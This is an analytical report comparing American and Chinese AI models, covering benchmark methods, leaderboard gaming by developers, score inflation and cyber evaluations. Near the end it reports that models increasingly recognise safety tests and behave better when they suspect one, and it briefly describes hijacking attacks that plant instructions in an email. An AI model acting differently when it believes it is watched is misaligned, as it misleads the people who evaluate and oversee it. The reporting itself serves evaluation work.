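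The gap in the benchmark results looks much smaller than a factor of 14. GPT-5.5 and V4 both scored 96 percent on PUMaC 2024, which uses problems from a school mathematics competition, and GPT-5.5 led by only 79 percent to 74 on the science questions of FrontierScience. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and V4 scored 46 percent. That is one of the widest differences in CAISI's table, but GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly were still only four times V4's.

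Part of the explanation is that any benchmark includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, which reduce the measured difference. The rest comes from a limitation of CAISI's formula, which gives each model a single capability value and so applies the same factor of 14 to mathematics, where V4 was level, as to abstract reasoning, where it was far behind. The factor is a fair summary of the five domains together, but it doesn't reliably predict the gap in any one of them.

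The choice of domains therefore matters a lot. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine benchmarks in CAISI's table, so it presumably counts for about as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. V4 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 and well on the mathematics benchmarks, so it would probably have come out closer to the American models if CAISI had weighted all nine equally.

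CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, and so was about eight months behind. (Judging by the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag was about two months.) In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the lag at six months. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The two estimates don't establish that China has gained two months since spring, because the July evaluation covers only four domains and omits abstract reasoning, V4's weak point. Some of the improvement is likely to be real, since CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Measuring how much would require running both models on the same tests.

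### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also uses item response theory, but it works with models' total scores on whole benchmarks rather than their results on single tasks. As scaling01 explains, the fit gives every benchmark two numbers of its own. The difficulty *D* is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent. The slope *α* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model of capability *C* should then score

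σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150, GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150 by definition, should score 50 percent. A model with an ECI of 158 should score 69 percent if the benchmark's slope is 0.1 and 92 percent if the slope is 0.3. The steeper benchmark separates the two models much better, and the fit takes that into account.

Epoch doesn't have to decide how much each benchmark should count, and it can score a model that has results for only some of them. Anthropic has adopted the same approach for its own index, which gives a rough check on whether one number per model is enough. On Anthropic's scale, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty of just under 130. Claude 3 Opus is slightly below that level, so it should score slightly less than 50 percent, and it actually scored 50.4 percent.

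Artificial Analysis chooses the tests in its Intelligence Index and decides how much each one counts, without adjusting for difficulty. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of the weight in the July 2026 version. scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general capability, which seems reasonable.

In Epoch AI's ECI data from December 2025, the highest Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Another Alibaba model had almost the same score, and Kimi K2 Thinking had 145.1. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, had 146.8, so at the end of the year no Chinese model had matched the score of an American model that was eight and a half months old.

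That is true of the best estimates, but the error ranges overlap. The range for o3 is 144.5 to 148.8, and the range for Qwen3-Max is much wider, at 139.8 to 153.2. At the bottom of its range, Qwen3-Max would be about as good as DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. At the top, it would be better than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and China would have been about a month behind. Several other Chinese models had scores close to Qwen3-Max's best estimate with narrower ranges, which makes a gap of only a month unlikely. Still, a difference of 1.5 ECI points is too small to base an argument on.

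Scores on the index can change even when the models don't, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them as new results arrive. By May 2026, Epoch scored DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, at 146.5 and o3 at 147.3. Epoch had been treating models as equal if they were within one point of each other. By that rule, DeepSeek-V3.2 now matched o3, seven and a half months after o3's release. Kimi K2 Thinking and o4-mini, whose scores had been almost identical, were now 1.3 points apart. The lags are more stable than the scores. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, so Kimi K2 Thinking is a little under seven months behind whichever of them is the better match.

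### From points to months

New models arrive every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two earlier American models. An analyst can count the lag from the lower-scoring American model, which makes it longer, or from the higher-scoring one, which makes it shorter. Another method is to draw a smooth trend line for each country and measure the distance between the lines.

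scaling01 did all of these for Kimi K3, on two indices. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, K3 came between Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, which had come out 37 days earlier. The lag was therefore between 1.2 and 1.6 months, with a middle estimate of about 1.5. Epoch had not yet published an official ECI for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary one of 155.5 from results that Epoch and Moonshot had released. On that scale K3 came between GPT-5.3-Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, and the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. The trend lines gave longer lags on both indices, 2.9 months on the first and 6.1 on the second.

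So in the week of its release, K3 was either six weeks or half a year behind, depending on the index. The most likely reason is that K3 is better at some tasks than others. The Intelligence Index gives weight to agent work and programming, at which K3 is very good. The ECI calculation included FrontierMath, on which K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. The ECI figure is also quite imprecise. scaling01 gives a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May scores, the bottom of that range is about the level of GPT-5.2 and the top is the level of GPT-5.5, so the lag could have been anywhere from less than three months to seven.

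Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* gives a still shorter estimate, with a headline that puts the gap at a couple of weeks. The article cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. The only leading American model less than two weeks old at K3's release was GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 scored lower than Sol on the Intelligence Index. An estimate of a couple of weeks therefore depends on treating K3 as roughly equal to Sol. That is defensible for programming, where K3 beat Sol on some tests, but not for the models as a whole.

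Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day in that period, it took the best Chinese model available and found the earlier American frontier model that it matched. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which dated from March 2023. A comparison in *are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, fits Epoch's average well, although it uses a different method that sets the best result of each period at 100. On that scale, DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

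An average of this kind will usually be longer than the lag on the day a new Chinese model comes out, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days later. It released the weights on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days, and by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. People can make Chinese models look closer or further behind by choosing which of these figures to quote.

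A lag also depends on how fast the leader is moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows this with data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and that the length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two:

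5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If closed models were instead doubling every four months, which is scaling01's figure for programming tasks, the same difference in ability would be a lag of 3.2 months. The lag would have fallen from 4.4 months because the leader had sped up, but a government that saw the fall might conclude that its rival was catching up.

Estimates of the lag also depend on what counts as a match. In a study of open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026, Epoch AI recalculated every score many times with random samples of the data. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This generous rule produced an average lag of four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average rose to six months. At the end of May, for example, the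 best open-weight model on the index was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6. The first closed model clearly above that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released more than six months earlier, in November 2025.

### Open-weight against closed is a different comparison

Many of the figures people quote about China actually measure how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. The two comparisons overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, but they can produce different estimates. For 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of three months behind closed ones, less than half its seven-month average for China. One likely reason is that some of the best open-weight models in those years were American, which shortened the open-weight lag but not China's. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July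 2024, was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count.

By 2026 the situation had reversed. The strongest American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of it. The best open-weight model is now Chinese and the closed frontier is American, so China's lag behind the United States can be no longer than the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on the same index. It may be shorter, since a Chinese company could have a better model that it offers only as a paid service. Qwen3-Max was such a model, and it narrowly had the top Chinese score at the end of 2025.

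Estimates of how far behind open-weight models are vary as much as those for Chinese models, and for similar reasons. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. This could mean that developers had tuned their models to the public tests, or that the private tests happened to cover skills at which open-weight models are weaker. Either way, estimates that include private tests will tend to be longer, which may help explain why CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is at the high end.

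The same analysis found the lag smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Raschka puts R1 at 130 days behind when it was released, nearly twice the lag of Llama 3.1 six months earlier. The two analyses differ on whether R1 was a high point for open-weight models, and there is no obvious way to decide between them because they used different tests.

### The newest estimates

In the most recent overall estimate, published on 3 December 2026, the American machine-learning researcher Raschka put Chinese models about three months behind American ones. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that an American model had first reached 93 days earlier.

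Raschka also estimates Kimi K3's lag at 95 days, compared with scaling01's 1.5 months, though both used data from the same testing firm. Raschka used the release date of K3's weights, 11 days after the model first became available. Using the earlier date reduces his figure to 84 days. He measured the lag from the first American model to match or exceed K3. With that rule and the earlier date, the Intelligence Index gives 37 days, less than half the lag on the index Raschka used.

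For cyber ability alone, the newest estimate of the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports on a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on it, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this result to 16 October 2026. It also lists a September result in which open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

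Earlier in the year, government testers had found shorter lags in cyber ability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June, level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch used different tests and a different scale, so its October figure doesn't show that the lag had widened again.

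Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. The article, published by the hardware magazine Tom's Hardware on 27 November, points to American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The nine-month figure describes a possible future lag, so it doesn't belong in a list of measurements.

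The main estimates of the lag are as follows.

| Source | Chinese or open-weight side | Scale | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China against the United States** | | | |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model, average for 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Item response, five domains | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Item response, four domains | 6 months |
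| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI (preliminary) | 5 months |
| **Open-weight against closed** | | | |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model, average for January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 months (6 with a stricter match) |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models, September 2026 | METR task length | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | ECI for cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
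| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Progress Index | 3 months |

### What depends on the measure

On all of these overall scales, the best publicly available American model is ahead of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI found that every model that led the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and results from CAISI and Artificial Analysis also put an American model first in 2026. The measured gap is a matter of months. Cheung and Wang reported that some leading Chinese founders think it is about two years, which is much longer than any of the test results show. The founders may have been thinking of something else, such as chips or models that American companies have not released.

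Chinese models lead in some skills. Kimi K3 reached the top of Arena's web development leaderboard. GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

The overall lag in months is much less certain. It tends to be shorter on scales that weight programming and office work heavily, and longer on those that include research mathematics, abstract reasoning or private tests. Nobody has shown that any of these mixtures is the right one. A company choosing a model to write its software could reasonably rely on the Intelligence Index. A defence ministry worried about cyberattacks would do better with the cyber results alone, where the lag in 2026 has been four to seven months.

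The measures differ on whether China is catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages fell through the first half of 2026, and the British institute found a shorter lag in cyber ability than a year earlier. But Epoch's average lag for open-weight models was four months in early 2026, up from three in the years before. On 1 September, after Kimi K3's release, Mozilla found a gap of five ECI points between the best open-weight and closed models, compared with Epoch's earlier average of eight. That could be the start of a trend or just the usual narrowing after a big release.

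Forecasts based on such trends deserve suspicion. When scaling01 extended the two countries' trend lines, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI. Dborin's *Prediction* discusses an extrapolation of the Intelligence Index in which open-weight models catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. Raschka's comparison, published that day, found the best open-weight model still three months behind.

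## Whether the published scores can be trusted

A benchmark score can be accurate and still mislead. A developer may choose a test because its model does well on it, train the model on the questions or similar ones, or enter many versions of the model and publish only the best result. A tester may also work harder to get good answers out of one model than another. These distortions matter most for a comparison of the United States and China if they affect one country more, because the order of the models would stay the same if every developer's scores were five points too high.

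### Choosing tests and training for them

Selective reporting is the easiest way to distort results without saying anything false. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, compares V4 Pro with three American models and two Chinese ones on 22 benchmarks. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks, but it clearly included some that V4 Pro didn't win. V4 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on six, tied on one and lost on ten. The report gives no GPT-5.4 score for the other five, partly because OpenAI's programming interface failed to answer many of DeepSeek's queries on very long documents.

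The choice of rival models can matter as much as the choice of tests. DeepSeek's table leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to the newsletter post *Model Drop*, V4 trailed both on every current benchmark they shared, by as much as 15 points. Both models were very new, so DeepSeek may not have had time to test them. But a reader who saw only the table would have thought V4 was closer to the frontier than it was.

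Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can easily happen by accident, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, where public benchmarks are posted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the resulting inflated scores can reflect memorised answers. Private tests avoid this problem, and so do new tests for a while. DeepSeek tested V4 Pro on problems from a February 2026 mathematics contest, held about two months before the model's release. V4 Pro scored 95 percent, compared with 98 percent for GPT-5.4 and 96 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It is unlikely to have memorised much of such a recent contest, so its skill at this kind of mathematics is probably genuine.

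A developer can also train a model on material that resembles a popular test without copying it. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, Epoch runs tests itself and draws on independent leaderboards. These precautions protect against false reports but are less effective against this kind of training, which raises a model's score whoever runs the test. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks should be less affected, since training for all of them is hard.

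### Private variants on Arena

Arena's leaderboard has a different weakness. A developer could test several variants of a model under anonymous labels, see each variant's rating privately, and publish only the one it preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also uses 5,800 comparisons collected from the site in early 2025 to identify the anonymous variants. Meta had 27 of them on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten.

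Publishing the best of several ratings inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus some random error. If the error has a standard deviation of *s*, the best of *N* ratings will on average exceed the true one by

*c* × *s*

where *c* is about 1.5 for ten variants and 2.2 for 50. With 3,000 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents, *s* is about six Elo points. Luck alone would therefore add roughly ten points with ten variants and 14 with 50.

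In its reply, Arena makes a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the bias fades as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains. They report about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The simulation assumes that the variants also differ in quality, and Arena objects that the amount of variation was arbitrary. So they mainly disagree about how much the variants of one model differ in quality.

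Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. As Arena points out, the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise, but a developer who can choose between two noisy ratings will publish the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, received 1,059 and 1,097. Their margins also overlap slightly, so some of the 38-point difference may be noise too, but it is almost as large as the 39 points that separated the best American and Chinese models on Arena in March 2026.

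Arena considers private testing useful because it helps developers find the version people like best. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This defence is reasonable as long as the public gets the version that was ranked. But when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in April 2025, users found it worse than they expected from its rank. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta may have entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

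Arena also gives developers data they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the same gain might not appear in human votes.

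Arena also disputes Singh and colleagues' figure for the share of comparisons that went to open models, but most of the gap comes from which models are counted as open. Arena puts the share at 40.9 percent and says that Singh and colleagues put it at only 8.8 percent. The lower figure excludes models whose weights are public but whose training data and code are not. Including them raises the share to 38.6 percent by Singh and colleagues' own numbers.

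If these practices distorted the comparison between the two countries, they probably favoured the United States. The heaviest users of private testing were American, and Arena showed the largest American companies' models most often. Arena also quietly stopped using 205 models while officially listing only 47 as retired. Of those 205, 64 percent were open, as most leading Chinese models are. Both sides in the dispute have a commercial interest in it. Several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.

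Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that launches a model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the models differ, Arena removes the rating. Arena marks a rating that includes votes from before the public release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers can still test several anonymous variants, see the results privately, and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. New votes remove the effect of luck in the early votes, but a developer can still release the version that best suits Arena's voters.

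### Unequal elicitation

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes, with prompts, tools and computing budget, to get a model's best performance. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on three school mathematics contests, it used a prompt supplied by the model's developer, Z.ai. The prompt contains only instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. GLM-5.2 came within a point and a half of GPT-5.5 on all three contests, so leaving out these few lines of formatting instructions could have made near-equality look like a clear American lead.

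DeepSeek also took extra care in prompting its own model. Its standard mathematics prompt calls for step-by-step reasoning, but for V4 Pro at its highest setting it used one that also requires a rigorous proof. Since prompts can have such large effects, very small leads don't mean much. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says the September model of that name surpassed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the programming test Deep-SWE, where it scored 74.2 percent to their 74.0 and 73.0 percent.

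### Two assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best-documented case of a developer and a government tester reaching different conclusions. CAISI judged the model to be eight months behind. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's own data showed it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

That makes the disagreement look bigger than it is. DeepSeek wrote that V4's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated that it trailed the frontier by three to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes this admission as broadly consistent with outside estimates of about seven months. DeepSeek's text and CAISI's estimate are therefore two to five months apart, rather than six.

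The two sets of tests share only two benchmarks. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, V4 scored 90 percent in both DeepSeek's and CAISI's tests, and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent in CAISI's. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a model has to fix real faults in software, V4 scored 80.6 percent in DeepSeek's tests and 74 in CAISI's. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent in DeepSeek's table and 79 in CAISI's. So on the same public test, V4 was level with Opus according to DeepSeek and five points behind according to CAISI.

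CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes). DeepSeek used its own agent framework and allowed up to 500 steps per task, while CAISI used a standard agent with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. The change may have lowered V4's score more than Opus's, perhaps because DeepSeek had developed V4 and its framework together.

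The tests that DeepSeek did not report account for most of the longer lag. On PortBench, where a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 computer security puzzles, V4 scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71, though CAISI estimated V4's score from a subset of the puzzles. V4's poor result on ARC-AGI-2, another test DeepSeek left out, added to the lag.

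PortBench is a private benchmark, so V4's result on it could mean that DeepSeek trained the model for public tests. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 gives results for more models on both PortBench and a public software test.

| Model | Country | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 90% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81% | 78% |
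| GLM-5.2 | China | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% |

The two Chinese models do badly on PortBench, but so does Opus 4.8, which beats GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test and loses to it by 17 on the private one. Treating a poor PortBench result as proof that a developer trained for public tests would mean accusing Anthropic of it too. A likelier explanation for at least part of the pattern is that PortBench measures a somewhat different skill, at which GPT-5.5 is unusually good.

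V4's other results weren't consistently better on public tests either. Two of those tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond and FrontierScience, are public, and V4 did badly on the first but slightly beat Opus 4.6 on the second. Still, an independent comparison of 17 benchmarks also found open-weight models further behind on private tests than on public ones. Some training for public tests is therefore likely, but nobody has shown how much of V4's eight-month gap it explains.

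CAISI's result weakens some of the Chinese developers' stronger claims. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 18 points below Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

### CAISI as a judge

CAISI is part of the US government. According to its 2025 announcement on DeepSeek, its duties include assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems", and its parent institute describes it as a key element in advancing American leadership in AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI shows the gap between the countries widening while Artificial Analysis's index shows it holding steady.

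That difference isn't good evidence of bias by itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the gap between the United States and China could grow on one metric and shrink on a similar one. CAISI's scale measures the odds of solving a task and Artificial Analysis's index averages test scores, so the two could easily give different results even if everyone involved were impartial.

The private tasks are a more serious problem. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, check its marking or look for tasks that favour one model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluation, which it defines to include any organisation that hides part of its testing process, as CAISI does with PortBench. But if CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them, and the test would no longer be useful.

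*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies can't audit their own accounts. It also argues that regulators rarely have the expertise to design good tests, though it promotes its own method for filling that gap. CAISI seems to be an exception, since it builds its own benchmarks and describes its statistics in detail, but its independence remains an open question.

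CAISI took several precautions when evaluating DeepSeek V4. It committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop tests on which V4 did well. It ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and gave every model the same agent software and token budgets. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check for errors in its set-up.

These precautions are good but incomplete. GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so reproducing the score shows that CAISI was running the model correctly, but not that its agent software suited V4. V4's weakest results include PortBench and the security puzzles, which both depend on that software. Choosing the tests in advance also can't rule out bias in the choice. CAISI already knew in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks, and it developed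 PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond itself. There is no evidence that it chose them because DeepSeek was behind in those fields, and a government has obvious reasons to care about both.

CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models. It found V4 cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant than other open-weight models to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in, say, an email to turn an AI agent against its user. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded. If CAISI were just producing propaganda, it would probably have left these findings out.

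On balance, CAISI's ranking of the models is believable, and its eight-month figure is one defensible estimate, probably towards the high end. The best test of that estimate would be for an organisation outside both governments to run PortBench with several kinds of agent software, including DeepSeek's.

### Chinese evaluators

The available evidence suggests that Chinese testers agree with CAISI about who is ahead, so CAISI's nationality matters much less than it would if they disagreed. In 2024 the Chinese evaluator SuperCLUE, which describes itself as an independent third party, also put American models first. It reported that OpenAI's o1-preview had widened the gap to about 8 percent, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*. SuperCLUE tests models in Chinese, which should, if anything, help the Chinese ones.

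SuperCLUE's ranking is two years old and does not cover V4. China has other evaluators, including FlagEval, OpenCompass and Concordia AI, which monitors the risks of frontier models. Recent results from them on the same American and Chinese models would be a stronger check, especially if some of the tests were private.

More recent Chinese statements come from parties with no obvious reason to flatter the United States. In October 2026 the state-run China Daily still put American models ahead, by around 3 percent. DeepSeek conceded that V4 trailed the frontier, as did Moonshot about Kimi K3. American and Chinese sources therefore seem to agree that the best public American models lead the best public Chinese ones, and to disagree only about the size of the lead.

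### Whether American developers inflate less

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) found no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese developers in how far their self-reported scores exceed independent ones. It used data from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and the website LLM Stats to match 194 self-reported scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The self-reported scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95 percent range of 3.5 to 6.6.

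The project appears to have a website but no paper, so its figures are provisional. The front page, published by the research fellowship SPAR, gives a *p*-value of 0.29 for the difference between the countries, while Donahue's own description gives 0.13. (A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none.) Both are well above the usual threshold for statistical significance, 0.05, but they can't both come from the same calculation on the same data. Donahue also used language models to help match the records, and a wrong match would produce a false discrepancy.

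Even if the figures are right, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the countries are equal. The published range implies that individual discrepancies vary by about 11 points around the average. If the 194 pairs were split evenly between the countries, the test would miss a true difference of three points about half the time. The data are therefore evidence against a very large difference, but there could be a moderate one in either direction.

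Developers know best how to prompt their own models, so an average inflation of five points would not necessarily mean dishonesty. But it would mislead anyone who compared a Chinese developer's own score with an independent score for an American model. Donahue estimates the gap between the countries at 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the scale, so a mismatch of five points could hide the American lead or make it look twice as large. Comparing two self-reported scores is safer if both developers inflate by about the same amount, and comparing two independent scores is safer still.

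Donahue attributes the narrowest estimate of the gap, 1.4 percent, to removing inflation from self-reported scores. That doesn't fit well with the project's other finding, because if developers in both countries inflate their scores equally, removing the inflation should leave the gap about the same.

### What developers leave out

Developers can also mislead readers by leaving results out, even unintentionally. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published results for programming and other skills but none for cyberattacks, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI. Another government would most want to see the missing results, but Z.ai's customers presumably cared more about programming.

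CAISI supplied the missing results within a month. GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of the security puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond, compared with 48 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 71 percent for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

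Safeguard results need extra caution because models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

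In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The strongest American models completed the whole attack in six or seven of ten attempts, while K3 completed it in one. The network had no active defenders, so these figures don't show how any of the models would do against a well-protected company.

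Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models behind the 76 percent average are unnamed. This makes the comparison hard to check, and the choice of models affects it a lot. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38 percent for Opus 4.8, only six to nine points above K3's score.

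Even the same tester can get different scores for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9, when CAISI tested it in early July, and 24.4 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later. A three-point difference is too small to change the conclusion that K3 was well behind the best American models, but it would matter in a comparison between two models with nearly equal scores.

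K3's cyber results would have been hard to guess from its high general scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one possible reason. An American official has alleged that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of advanced cyber skills. The allegation is unproven, but the explanation shows why a government can't safely infer a missing cyber score from the scores a developer publishes.

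Some Chinese developers have since begun to report on their models' cyber abilities themselves. DeepSeek published cyber results for V4.1 Flash in September and called them the best of any open-source model. In October, Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). In his newsletter post *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Andreas Maier called the company's account of how it measured and reduced this ability frank and unusual for a model launch. He also pointed out that outsiders could not check the figures until Moonshot released the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

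## Whether released models show what each country has

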